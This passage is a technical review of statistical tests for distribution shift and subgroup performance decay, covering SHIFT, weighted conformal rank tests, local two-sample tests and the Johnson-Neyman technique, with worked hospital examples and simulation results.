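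The held-back source cases can reveal this mistake, much as actual cases do in the formula for Γ in the previous section. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, give the corrected formula for the whole population, and SHIFT uses the same idea inside the marked set:

estimated rise = average of (ℓ − Ẑ_0(X)) over marked target cases − weighted average of (ℓ − Ẑ_0(X)) over marked source cases

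The weights are density ratios, scaled to average one within the marked set. In the example, the marked source patients have an actual error rate six points above Ẑ_0, and subtracting those six points gives the correct value of zero.

The weights come from another fitted model and will also contain errors. As with Γ, the estimate is right on average if either Ẑ_0 or the weights are right. When both are wrong, the bias is roughly the product of the two errors. An error of six points in Ẑ_0 and of 10% in the weights leaves a bias of at most about 0.6 points. The theory requires this product to shrink faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows, which happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Flexible machine-learning models can often reach that rate.

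In simulations by Feng and colleagues, 90% confidence intervals from the corrected estimates contained the true value close to 90% of the time as the samples grew, while intervals from uncorrected estimates did not. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues where only the covariates shifted, the uncorrected version wrongly rejected the null hypothesis for outcome-conditional shift, while the corrected version controlled the type I error.

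Singh and colleagues' test statistic is the estimated rise minus τ. To simulate what chance would produce, they give every held-back case a random weight from a standard normal distribution, recompute a version of the statistic centred on zero, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these simulated values that exceed the observed statistic.

### False alarms and missed subgroups

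The training half alone determines the marked set, so we can treat it as a subgroup chosen before the held-back cases were collected. If no subgroup of at least the minimum size has a rise above τ, then the marked set doesn't either, provided it is large enough, and a valid test at the 5% level will reject at most about 5% of the time. This holds however many patterns the training models considered, because the held-back outcomes played no part in the choice.

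This guarantee holds for large samples and requires the two domains to overlap. Singh and colleagues limit the domain classifier's probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the density ratios, but one source case can still count about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one.

This approach reduces power. In the earlier case of 2,000 patients per hospital with half held back, about 100 per hospital are left in the region. If the detector marks exactly that region, the estimate of the 15-point rise has a standard error of about 6.2 points, so it must exceed 5 + 1.645 × 6.2 = 15.2 points for the test to reject at the 5% level. That happens just under half the time. If the detector finds only half of the region, the power falls to about 31%.

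Testing one set instead of all of them is conservative, since the null hypothesis may be false because of a subgroup that the detector missed or found only in part. Singh and colleagues accept this loss of power to get a test that needs fewer assumptions and behaves better in small samples. They also note that an analyst can recover some power by cross-fitting, which means swapping the roles of the two halves of the data and combining the results.

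A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that every subgroup is safe. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), whose group overlaps with the one behind SHIFT, make this point about audits of a single AI system in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Their null hypothesis, which is similar to SHIFT's, is that every subgroup with at least a share ε of the cases has an average score of at least some threshold q. Finding a failing subgroup shows that the system is not robust, but an auditor who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. They prove that passing an audit certifies the system only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy is sure to eventually find a failing subgroup when one exists.

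Zhou and colleagues' procedure also avoids setting data aside. The auditor picks a subgroup, checks one case from it, and updates a running number that starts at 1. With an accuracy threshold of q = 0.9 and a bet that the true accuracy is 0.7, a correct answer multiplies the number by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and a wrong one by 0.3/0.1 = 3, so three wrong answers at the start take it to 27. If the system is at least 90% accurate in each subgroup, the number doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore choose the next subgroup after seeing the earlier results, and can stop at any time. Zhou and colleagues report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 cases in some experiments. But they compare one system with a fixed threshold, so their procedure does not show whether accuracy fell between two domains.

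### When the cases changed instead

SHIFT also tests whether covariate shift raises the loss within any subgroup. Its null hypothesis is that E_1[Z_0(X) | X ∈ A] − E_0[Z_0(X) | X ∈ A] is at most τ for every allowed subgroup. This difference keeps the relationship between outcome and covariates as it was in the source and changes only the mix of cases. The subgroup with the largest rise is harder to find in this test, because whether a case belongs in it depends on the subgroup's overall size in each domain. Singh and colleagues try a grid of values for two constants and keep the subgroup with the largest rise among those they find.

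Covariates unrelated to the model's errors can trigger this test. Suppose the error rate is 40% for patients with an emergency visit and 10% for the others, and half the patients at each hospital had a visit. Which ward a patient slept on has no effect on errors, but 80% of source patients and 20% of target patients slept on the east ward. The subgroup "had an emergency visit or slept on the east ward" then has an error rate of 27% at the source and 35% at the target, because the ward condition adds fewer patients without a visit at the target. To avoid such findings, Singh and colleagues first drop the covariates uncorrelated with the loss, using only the training half to decide which ones.

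### How well it did in simulations

Singh and colleagues measured power on simulated data, where they knew which cases were affected. Each case had ten normally distributed covariates. The relationship between outcome and covariates changed only where the first covariate was above 3.5 or below −3.5, which was true of 7.8% of cases. In that subgroup, that covariate's coefficient in the logistic model for the outcome fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The model's overall accuracy dropped by 0.5 points, which implies a drop of about six points within the subgroup.

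Singh and colleagues compared SHIFT with two kernel methods, which rely on a measure of similarity between cases. The kernel conditional independence test checks whether the loss is independent of the domain once the covariates are known. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the joint distribution of loss and covariates between domains by finding the smooth function whose average differs most. Because these methods test for a difference of any size, Singh and colleagues set τ to zero, with ε at 5%. They also ran a version where only the first covariate's mean shifted. The table gives the share of simulated datasets in which each method rejected the null hypothesis, with intervals in brackets.

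| What changed | SHIFT | Kernel independence test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome given covariates | 0.56 (0.42–0.70) | 0.26 (0.16–0.40) | 0.06 (0.02–0.16) |
| Covariates only | 0.94 (0.84–0.98) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.46 (0.32–0.60) |

SHIFT did clearly better, and maximum mean discrepancy detected the outcome change about as often as a test that rejects at random 5% of the time. Part of SHIFT's advantage comes from the set-up, because it tests only for rises in loss and the simulated change was a rise, while the kernel methods test for any difference in ten dimensions. Even so, SHIFT missed the subgroup in 44% of the datasets.

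The published details of this experiment conflict. The main text gives 8,000 cases per domain, split into halves, and 25 simulated datasets. An appendix gives 2,000 cases for this comparison, reduced because the kernel methods were slow, with 20% used for fitting and 80% for testing. The appendix is probably right, since it includes a reason for the smaller number. Rates of 0.26 and 0.06 are also impossible with 25 datasets, but the rates and intervals fit 50. If there were 2,000 cases, the detector learned from about 31 affected cases per domain, which makes a power of 0.56 more impressive than it would be with 8,000.

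Singh and colleagues also report that SHIFT recovered the true subgroup with 73.7% accuracy for the outcome change and 41.9% for the covariate change, which they call reasonable. If accuracy means the share of all cases classified correctly, a detector that marked nobody would have scored 92% on the outcome change. Low accuracy is unsurprising with τ at zero, because the detector marks every case whose fitted difference is even slightly positive, and noise pushes many unaffected cases above zero. The test can still have useful power when the marked set is a poor guide to who was affected, because the affected cases raise the set's average.

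### Finding the variables behind the decay

If SHIFT rejects the null hypothesis for outcome-conditional shift, it goes on to look for a small set of covariates that accounts for the decay. For each candidate set X_s, it constructs a hypothetical target in which the relationship changed only through those covariates:

p_s(y | x) = p_1(y | x_s, μ_0(x))

where μ_0(x) is the probability of the outcome at the source. To find a patient's risk under this hypothetical change, take all target patients with the same values of X_s and the same source risk, and use their average outcome rate. The source risk has to be there because the other covariates still predict the outcome. As Feng and colleagues explain, a formula that used X_s alone would fit badly even if nothing had changed.

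Few patients share exactly the same source risk, and conditioning on an exact value also invalidates the bias correction. Feng and colleagues solved this by rounding the source risk to one of a fixed number of levels, and SHIFT uses 40.

Let Z_s(x) be the model's expected loss under the hypothetical change. The null hypothesis for X_s is that E_1[Z_1(X) − Z_s(X) | X ∈ A] is at most τ for every allowed subgroup A. Under this hypothesis, X_s explains the decay in every allowed subgroup to within the tolerance τ.

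In the two-hospital example, every patient has a source risk of 20%, so only X_s matters. Letting the relationship change with both age and admissions gives a risk of 35% in the region, which explains all of the decay there. Letting it change with admissions alone gives 27.5% for all patients with two or more admissions, because only half of them are over 65, and leaves 7.5 points of the decay in the region unexplained. Letting it change with age alone gives 25% for everyone over 65 and leaves 10 points unexplained. At a tolerance of five points, only age and admissions together explain the decay well enough.

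SHIFT flags a candidate when the test fails to reject its null hypothesis, which reverses the usual roles. If one of the candidates is the true explanation, SHIFT will flag it at least 95% of the time in large samples. With little data, however, the test has little power and rarely rejects, so SHIFT flags many candidates, including wrong ones. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 held-back target patients, 100 of them in the region. The estimate of what admissions leave unexplained has a standard error of about three points, and the true value is only 2.5 points above the tolerance. The test would fail to reject about four times in five, and SHIFT would then flag admissions as an explanation on their own.

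Singh and colleagues acknowledge this. In their simulation of covariate shift, the corrected tests had lower power and tended to flag more sets than necessary. They argue that an analyst may prefer this if missing a possible fix is worse than checking an extra one. The flags are then a shortlist for a human expert, which seems a fair way to use them. But SHIFT's plots show each candidate's p-value as its "flag strength", and a large p-value can come from a small sample as easily as from a good explanation.

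In a simulation with four covariates, the first covariate's coefficient fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the second's fell from 0.5 to 0.4, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%. With enough data, SHIFT flagged only the first covariate at a tolerance of five points. A regression with the correct formula flagged both, since both coefficients had changed, but it doesn't take the tolerance into account. A method that measures each variable's importance flagged neither. Importance cannot be negative, and Singh and colleagues show that this method's confidence intervals contain the true value far less often than they should when the importance is close to zero. This is one of their reasons for using tests.

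### Changes that don't raise the loss

With a yes/no outcome and the misclassification loss, Z_1(x) − Z_0(x) equals D(x) where the model predicts "no" and −D(x) where it predicts "yes". SHIFT can therefore detect that an outcome has become more common among cases where the model predicts "no", or less common where it predicts "yes". Changes in the opposite direction lower the loss, and the null hypothesis allows the loss to fall by any amount. In the first section's example, readmissions fell among patients whom the model predicted would not return, so SHIFT would not detect the change however many patients the hospitals had.

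The procedure works for any quantity computed from the outcome and the prediction, so an analyst who wants to know how two places differ can replace the loss with the outcome itself. With ℓ = Y, the expected losses become average outcomes, and the detector marks cases where D(x) exceeds τ. The analyst can then run it again with ℓ = −Y to find falls in the average outcome. Running two tests would require a stricter threshold for each.

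### The rule is not the set that passed the test

The detector compares two machine-learning models, which often consist of hundreds of trees, so a person cannot read the marked set directly. Singh and colleagues use a separate program to fit a short list of if–then conditions that approximates the marked set, and they report those conditions. In their study of insurance coverage, the marked set contained 50.6% of the target cases. The p-value applies to the marked set itself, not to the conditions that approximate it.

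For some data, no rule is available to describe the subgroup. Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a classifier of toxic online comments, treating comments that mention women as the target and the rest as the source. The covariates were 768 numbers that a language model computed from each comment. SHIFT found a subgroup with a large loss of accuracy due to covariate shift (p-value 0.00) and no evidence of one due to outcome-conditional shift (p-value 0.83). They then described the subgroup by comparing its comments across the two domains, using GPT-4o and their own reading. They concluded that the target comments discussed politics, race and identity more, which is a useful description but has no p-value.

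How much the gap matters depends on how well the rule fits. In the two-hospital example, suppose the marked set is the true region and contains 100 held-back patients from each hospital. Suppose also that the fitted rule covers 120 patients per hospital, 80 of them from the region. The average rise among those covered by the rule is then 10 points, compared with 15 in the region. In each hospital, a reader who applies the rule will count 40 patients as affected whose risk hasn't changed, and will miss 20 whose risk has.

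The analyst can test the rule directly with the same corrected estimate. If the analyst fits the rule on the training half, it is a fixed set when applied to the held-back half, so the estimate remains valid. This test has less power, however. For the 120 patients in this example, the chance of rejecting at a tolerance of five points is about 23%, compared with 48% for the marked set, and raising it to 48% would take about three times as many held-back patients. The analyst could also test the marked set first and the rule only if that test rejects, which keeps the chance of any false report at 5%. This would often give good evidence that some subgroup is affected but no confirmed rule for finding its members.

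Another way is to use a detector that people can read. Singh and colleagues mention, as an alternative to subtracting two models, fitting the detector in one step by predicting ℓ − Ẑ_0(X) − τ from the covariates of the target's training cases. If that model is a shallow decision tree, the leaves with positive predictions define the marked set, so the p-value applies to the same rule that people read. This should lose very little power if the affected cases follow a simple rule, as in the two hospitals. Otherwise, the tree will include unaffected cases and leave out affected ones, and the test will have less power than one based on a more flexible detector.

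## Testing first whether the relationship changed at all

Algorithm 1 and SHIFT both look for a group of affected cases, but some statisticians think an analyst should first find out whether the relationship changed for any cases. Many methods for using a model in a new setting reweight the source data by the density ratio, which is correct only if the outcome has the same distribution given the covariates in both domains. Hu and Lei propose testing this assumption before relying on it. They advise caution with such methods if the test rejects the assumption, and say only that the methods may be plausible if it does not.

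The null hypothesis is that, for every value of the covariates, the outcome has the same distribution in the source and target domains. This is stricter than SHIFT's null hypothesis, which allows falls and small rises in the loss. Because the stricter hypothesis concerns the whole distribution, a test of it could also detect the change in the first section's example, where the outcome's mean stayed at 0 and only its spread changed.

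### Ranking target cases among source cases

Hu and Lei base their test on conformal prediction, which uses ranks to turn a model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a source hospital and a target hospital have the same patient mix and the same relationship between outcome and covariates. We compute a score for each of nine source patients and one target patient from their covariates and outcome. All ten patients come from the same distribution, so the target patient's score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. If target patients keep ranking near the bottom, the patient mix, the relationship, or both differ between the hospitals.

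This fails when the patient mixes differ, because a target patient may rank low just for being older. Hu and Lei correct for this with the density ratio g(x) = q(x)/p(x). If the relationship is the same at both hospitals and we see the ten patients without knowing which one came from the target, the probability that a particular patient did is proportional to g at that patient's covariates. They therefore add up the density ratios of the patients who score below the target patient, rather than counting those patients, and divide by the total for all ten. With random tie-breaking, this weighted rank U is uniform between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis.

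The full procedure has four steps:

1. Split the cases from each domain at random into a fitting part and a testing part.
2. On the fitting part, estimate the density ratio g(x) and a score V(x, y).
3. Give each of the K target cases in the testing part its own batch of m source cases, and compute the target case's weighted rank U within that batch.
4. Average the K ranks and compute T = √(12K) × (1/2 − average U). Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if T is above 1.645.

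The factor of 12 is there because a uniform variable has variance 1/12. Separate batches keep the ranks independent, so T is approximately standard normal when K is large. This is the 2020 version of the test, and it needs many source cases. The later, published version compares every target case with every source case. Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, write its statistic as

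θ̂ = average over all source–target pairs (i, j) of g(X_i) × 1[V(X_i, Y_i) < V(X_j, Y_j)]

Its expected value is also 1/2 under the null hypothesis, but it needs a different variance formula because the pairs overlap.

### What the score has to capture

If the density ratios are right, the test has the correct type I error with any score, but its power depends on the score. Suppose readmissions rise from 20% at one hospital to 35% at the other in one group of patients, and fall from 20% to 5% in another group of the same size. If the score is the outcome itself, 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise, the scores have the same distribution at both hospitals and the test cannot detect the change.

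Hu and Lei therefore use the conditional density ratio:

V(x, y) = p(y | x) / q(y | x)

The score is the probability of outcome y at the source divided by its probability at the target, for a patient with covariates x. In the group where readmissions rose, patients who return have the lower score, 0.20/0.35 = 0.57. In the group where they fell, patients who do not return have the lower score, 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The lower score is more common at the target in both groups, so target patients rank below the middle on average. Hu and Lei prove that the average rank is below 1/2 whenever the conditional distributions differ, provided the batches are large enough. They point out that common conformal scores, such as the size of a model's error, lack this property.

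An analyst can estimate V with two classifiers that distinguish source cases from target cases, one using the covariates and the outcome and the other using only the covariates. Each classifier gives a density ratio, and dividing the first by the second gives the density ratio for the outcome conditional on the covariates.

To see the arithmetic, take the over-65s again, where the density ratio is 0.4 for patients without an emergency visit and 1.6 for patients with one. Suppose the readmission rate stays at 10% for patients without a visit and rises from 40% to 60% for the others. Patients with a visit then score 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 if they return and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if they do not, and everyone else scores 1. Here are four source patients from the testing part:

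| Emergency visit | Returned | Density ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.4 | 1 |
| no | no | 0.4 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| yes | yes | 1.6 | 0.67 |

The density ratios add up to 4. For simplicity, this example leaves out the target patient's own weight, as the version with all pairs does, and counts ties as one half. A target patient who had a visit and returned has no source patient below and one tie, so the rank is 0.5 × 1.6/4 = 0.2. The rank is 2.4/4 + 0.5 × 1.6/4 = 0.8 for a target patient who had a visit and did not return, and 1.6/4 + 0.5 × 0.8/4 = 0.5 for a target patient without a visit. If the target sample has two patients of the first kind and one of each other kind, the average rank is 0.425.

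That is below one half, but T is only about 0.5, so four patients are too few to show a change. With these readmission rates and many source patients, the average rank approaches 0.404, and about 25 target patients would give an even chance of rejecting the hypothesis of no change. The change in this example is very large and affects 80% of the target's over-65s, so a smaller one would take more patients to detect.

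### Wrong weights cause false alarms

The type I error depends on how well the analyst estimates g. Hu and Lei simulated data with five covariates, four of which had different means in the two domains. In one version nothing else differed, and in the other the outcome was also higher for every target case, by half the standard deviation of the noise. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated datasets in which the test rejected at the 5% level, with batches of ten source cases.

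| Target cases | Logistic regression, no change | Logistic regression, outcome raised | Random forest, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.055 | 0.478 | 0.139 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.741 | 0.256 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.930 | 0.357 |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

Logistic regression, the correct model for the density ratio in this simulation, did well, and a neural network did about as well. Random forests gave poor estimates of the density ratio, and false alarms became more frequent with more data because the errors in the weights shrank more slowly than the random noise in T. When Hu and Lei used the true density ratios and kept the random forest only for the score, the false alarm rate returned to about 5%.

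An analyst with real data does not know the true density ratios. Hu and Lei suggest checking the domain classifier's error rate on fresh cases and treating the test with caution if that rate is high. The error rate can help choose between two classifiers, but a high rate alone is a poor warning sign. If two hospitals have identical patient mixes, the best possible classifier is wrong half the time, even though the density ratio is exactly 1 for every patient and easy to estimate.

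Estimating g requires only covariates, which hospitals have as soon as patients arrive. When target outcomes are scarce, Hu and Lei suggest estimating g from cases without outcomes and saving the cases with outcomes for the score and the test.

### Correcting for errors in the density ratio

Chen and Lei reduce the dependence on g with the same kind of correction as in Γ and SHIFT. Let α(x) be the probability that a source case with covariates x scores lower than a randomly drawn target case. Their corrected statistic is

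θ̂ + (average of α over target cases) − (average of g × α over source cases)

If the density ratios are right, the two averages are equal and the correction is zero on average. Otherwise, the correction cancels the bias in θ̂ except for a remainder that, as in SHIFT, is a product of two errors, here those in g and α.

Suppose the over-65s have the same scores as before, but the relationship has not changed, so the readmission rates are 10% and 40% at both hospitals. Then α is 0.58 for patients without an emergency visit and 0.48 for those with one. With the true density ratios, 0.4 and 1.6, the statistic is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.48 = 0.50. With fitted ratios of 0.2 and 1.8, it is 0.49, and the correction adds back 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01.

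In the two-hospital example, where readmissions rise by 15 points for a tenth of the patients, even a perfect score lowers the statistic by only 0.014, so a shift of 0.01 is not negligible.

Chen and Lei compared the corrected and uncorrected tests on simulated data, with 500 datasets per setting. They used n cases for the test and another 2n to fit the score. To simulate a change, they raised the outcome by 0.5 with 5 covariates and by 0.25 with 500 covariates.

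| Covariates | n | Type I error, corrected | Type I error, uncorrected | Power, corrected | Power, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.076 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 5 covariates the uncorrected statistic was too high, which halved the power at the smallest sample size. With 500 it was too low, so the test gave false alarms most of the time at n = 250, and its higher power there means little. The correction helped a lot in both settings, but with 500 covariates and n = 1,000 the corrected test still gave false alarms 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

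The choice of model can also decide the result on real data. Both pairs of researchers used 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, split into two samples by air speed. Hu and Lei's test rejected with logistic regression (median p-values of 0.003 or less) but not with a neural network (0.29 to 0.50). They trust the neural network, which separated the two samples more accurately. But they had removed air speed from the covariates before testing. If air speed affects noise beyond what the other four covariates capture, the relationship between noise and those four did differ between the samples, and logistic regression gave the right answer. Chen and Lei's corrected test rejected unless both g and α came from a flexible combination of several machine-learning models.

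### Comparing each target case with its neighbours

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, avoid density ratios in the weights by ranking each target case mostly against source cases with similar covariates. If the relationship has not changed, a source case and a target case with the same covariates are equally likely to have the higher score, however common those covariates are in each domain. The statistic is a weighted average of 1/2 − 1[V_j < V_i] over all source–target pairs, where V is now the target density over the source density and the weight falls as the distance between the two cases grows. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic is approximately normal in large samples.

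A bandwidth sets how near a source case must be to a target case to count. If it is too wide, the pairs differ in their covariates as well as their domain, and their scores can differ for that reason alone. If it is too narrow, hardly any source cases are near enough. Suppose ten covariates are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a source case counts as near when every covariate is within 0.25 of the target case's value. On average, only about one source case in 4,000 is near a given target case. The method therefore seems best suited to data with few covariates, or to the few covariates that matter most. Wu and colleagues report better validity and power than existing methods in their experiments, but the largest comparison of these tests, which comes next, does not include their method.

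Wu and colleagues also use localized ranks to flag individual target cases whose outcomes do not fit the source relationship. At any sample size, their procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The proof requires the covariates to have the same distribution in both samples, so it does not cover two hospitals with different patient mixes.

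### Two general ways to build a test

The rank test is one of many possible tests. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to adapt existing tests to this problem. They also prove that a test valid for every pair of distributions with continuous covariates has no power, so both approaches need assumptions about the data.

One way is to pool the cases and record each one's domain in a variable Z. The relationship is the same in both domains exactly when Y is independent of Z given X, and statisticians have many tests for conditional independence. Most of these tests assume that each case's domain is random, but here the analyst has a fixed number of cases from each domain. To make the domain random, Lee and colleagues draw the number of source cases from a binomial distribution, keep that many, and fill the rest of the sample with target cases. They set the total slightly below the full sample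 size so that neither domain is likely to run out. With 1,000 cases per domain and their settings, this discards about 5% of the data. If a domain does run out, the procedure accepts the null hypothesis.

For example, the generalised covariance measure, by Shah and Peters, multiplies two residuals for each case: the outcome and the domain label, each minus its predicted value given the covariates. If target patients return more often than their covariates predict, the products are positive on average. A rise in one group and a fall in another can cancel, because the products can be positive or negative. The measure also does not detect a change in the outcome's spread that leaves its mean unchanged.

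The other way is to reweight one sample by the density ratio, as in the first section, and then apply any ordinary test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. In one version, the analyst trains a classifier to tell the reweighted source cases from the target cases and checks whether it does better than chance on fresh cases. This can be hard. In the two-hospital example, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.75% of the time, because nine patients in ten provide no information about which hospital they came from.

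In the May 2026 version of their paper, Lee and colleagues compared 12 tests, including the rank test and its corrected form. In one experiment, the outcome was a linear function of ten covariates plus very heavy-tailed noise, and the change added 0.5 to the outcome for every target case. They ran the experiment with unrestricted covariates, where some density ratios are extreme, and again with every covariate limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows how often six of the tests rejected at a sample size of 2,000.

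| Test | Unrestricted, no change | Unrestricted, outcome raised | Restricted, no change | Restricted, outcome raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rank test | 0.030 | 0.688 | 0.062 | 0.996 |
| Corrected rank test | 0.060 | 0.674 | 0.044 | 0.994 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.064 | 0.990 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, all pairs | 0.070 | 0.094 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 0.044 | 0.702 | 0.060 | 0.930 |
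| Conditional maximum mean discrepancy | 0.056 | 0.490 | 0.082 | 1.000 |

Where the domains overlapped well, all six tests had power above 90%. Where they overlapped poorly, the classifier test and the reweighted maximum mean discrepancy almost never detected a change that affected every case. The conditional version in the last row comes from Yan, Li and Zhang, who smooth over nearby covariate values instead of estimating density ratios. It lost less power but takes much longer to run.

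The correction made little difference here, unlike in Chen and Lei's results. A likely reason is that Lee and colleagues used 80% of the data to estimate density ratios for these tests, which would leave less bias to correct.

No test was best in every experiment. When the main change was in the variance of the outcome, the generalised covariance measure lost its power, and tests that need only the density ratio of the covariates did better than the rank tests. On a dataset of superconducting materials with 81 covariates, several tests based on density ratios gave too many false positives when the ratios were estimated with a linear model, and did much better with a more flexible one. For a difference in means with good overlap, the rank test looks like a sensible default. With poor overlap or many covariates, it would be safer to run tests of both kinds and be suspicious of the results if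 they disagree.

### Using a global test as a gate

A rejection shows that the relationship differs for some cases but not which ones, so a manager comparing two hospitals would not know which patients to follow up. The null hypothesis also allows no difference at all, so with enough data the test rejects even when the differences are too small to matter. For example, if every patient's readmission risk is 20% at one hospital and 22% at the other, the rank test with a perfect score and 18,000 test patients per hospital rejects about 95% of the time.

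The test has the opposite problem when the relationship changes only in a small region, and it often misses the change. In the two-hospital example with 1,000 test patients per hospital, 100 of them in the region, the standard error of the rank statistic is about 0.013 and the change moves it by 0.014, so the test rejects about 29% of the time. A one-sided comparison of readmission rates inside the region, with no tolerance, would reject about 78% of the time. The rank test has much less power because the other 900 patients at each hospital contribute only random ranks. The 78% assumes the analyst already knows the region, so it is an upper limit for most searches.

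The global test is a single test, so it needs no correction for searching. The analyst can use it as a gate, looking for regions only if it rejects at the 5% level. If the relationship did not change, the chance of reporting any region is then at most 5%, however many regions the analyst would have tried and even if the search reuses the same data. This guarantee would have been useful for Algorithm 1, which has none.

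The guarantee only covers the case where the relationship changed nowhere. If it changed for one group and the global test rejects, an analyst who then tests many unchanged regions should still expect some false findings, just as without the global test. The search needs its own protection against false findings, and once it has that, the global test adds little. SHIFT, for example, needs no correction for searching because it tests only one set.

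Testing first also limits the power of the search that follows. In the two-hospital example, a search that runs only if the rank test rejects finds the region at most 29% of the time, however good the search is. The choice of first test matters too, since the generalised covariance measure would block a search for changes in spread.

A global test fits best when the decision is also global, such as whether to reweight a whole source dataset and use it at a new hospital. Even then, a failure to reject is reassuring only if the test had a good chance of detecting a change large enough to matter. For someone who already suspects that a small group is affected, it seems better to skip the global test, search for the group, and test what the search finds on fresh data.

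If the test rejects, the analyst can use the fitted score V to look for where the relationship changed. In the two-hospital example, the true score is 1 for every unaffected patient and 0.57 or 1.23 inside the region, so patients with scores far from 1 are the natural place to start. But noise also moves the fitted scores of unaffected patients away from 1, much as it inflated the distances in Algorithm 1.

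## Tests that answer at each covariate value

A global test does not show where the relationship changed, so some statisticians have built tests for a difference at each covariate value. These tests produce a set of values where the evidence for a difference is strong enough. The more careful versions also limit the chance that the set includes any value where there is no difference.

### Two lines and the values where they differ

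Palmer Johnson and Jerzy Neyman published the oldest of these tests in 1936 for educational research. The analyst fits a straight line in each of two groups, subtracts one line from the other, and solves for the covariate values where the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant.

Teresa Johnson (2016), in *Violation of the homogeneity of regression slopes assumption in ANCOVA*, gives invented data for 40 students, 20 in each of two teaching treatments. The covariate x is a student's score before the teaching, and the outcome is the score afterwards. If the first treatment plays the part of the source and the second that of the target, the fitted lines are 25.31 + 1.005x and 79.37 + 0.089x, so the estimated difference is

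D̂(x) = 54.06 − 0.916x

The lines cross at a pre-test score of about 59. Students who scored below that did better under the second treatment, and those who scored above it did better under the first. The average final scores do not differ significantly (p = 0.10), partly because the gap changes direction.

The standard error of D̂(x) depends on x:

SE(x)² = s² × [1/n_P + 1/n_Q + (x − x̄_P)²/S_P + (x − x̄_Q)²/S_Q]

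Here s² = 14.88 is the variance of the outcomes around the lines, each group has 20 students, and x̄_P = 51.95 and x̄_Q = 54.30 are the average pre-test scores. S_P = 5,037 and S_Q = 5,092 are the sums of squared deviations of the pre-test scores from those averages. The standard error is about 1.2 near the average scores and 2.4 at a score of 80, because an error in a slope shifts the line more at scores far from the average.

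With 40 students, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 2.03 standard errors. The difference is 8.3 points, or 6.6 standard errors, at a score of 50, and 0.9 points, or less than one standard error, at 58. Squaring both sides of D̂(x) = ±2.03 × SE(x) gives a quadratic equation with solutions 56.3 and 62.2, so the groups differ significantly below 56.3 and above 62.2. Sometimes the equation has no real solutions, or its solutions lie outside the observed data. *Moderation analysis in two-instance repeated measures designs* notes that methodologists advise against interpreting solutions outside the data.

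The 5% error rate applies to a single score that the analyst chose in advance. Reading off the whole region uses the test at every score at once, so if the two true lines were identical, the chance of finding a difference at one or more scores would be up to about 14%.

*On the Johnson-Neyman technique and some extensions thereof* (Potthoff, 1964) fixes this problem by replacing the multiplier 2.03 with √(2F) = 2.55, where F = 3.26 is the 5% critical value of the F distribution with 2 and 36 degrees of freedom. The factor of 2 is the number of unknowns, an intercept and a slope, that determine the difference between the lines. A joint confidence region for these unknowns gives an interval for D(x) at every x, and at least 95% of the time all the intervals contain the true difference. The region of significance shrinks to scores below 55.6 and above 63.1. Teresa Johnson prints 55.4 and 62.2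 because her calculation uses the raw sums of squared scores where the formula requires sums of squared deviations from each group's average.

The same intervals can show where the groups differ by more than five points. At those values of x, |D̂(x)| must exceed five points plus 2.55 standard errors. In these data that holds for x below 50.1 and above 69.4.

The technique also works with two or more covariates, as Potthoff (1963) describes in an earlier report with the same title. Its weak point is the assumption that the relationship in each group is a straight line. The source line predicts 105 for a pre-test score of 79, but the student with that score got 99, and the best students' scores level off near 100. The usual model, set out in *On tests of treatment-covariate interactions*, also assumes normal errors with the same variance in both groups. In these data, the outcomes have a standard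 deviation of about 4.6 points around the source line and 2.9 around the target line.

The lines also extend without limit, and the estimated gap grows with every point above 63.1, so the method would report a difference even at a score of 500. In *johnson neyman*, the manual page for a current program, Long warns that regions beyond the observed range are extrapolations. The program prints that range separately and has an option to control the false discovery rate.

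### Local tests without straight lines

An analyst who fits flexible models instead of lines doesn't need to know the shape of the relationship. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2018) develops a test of this kind for a simpler question, whether two samples have the same density at a given point. The test pools the samples and estimates the probability that a case at x comes from the second sample, as the domain classifier π(x) does. If the samples have the same distribution, this probability equals the second sample's share of the pooled data at every x.

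At each point the analyst wants to check, the statistic is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the overall share. To see how large it could get by chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the sample labels at random, refits the model and recomputes the statistic. The p-value at a point is roughly the share of shuffles that give a larger value. The analyst then corrects for testing many points and reports those that remain significant.

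The test was applied to galaxies with high and low rates of star formation, described by seven measurements of their shape. With a random forest, it found the shapes at which one population was significantly denser than the other. With nearest-neighbour or kernel regression, the test's performance provably depends on the data's intrinsic dimension. If the seven measurements mostly vary along two directions, the problem is about as hard as one with two measurements.

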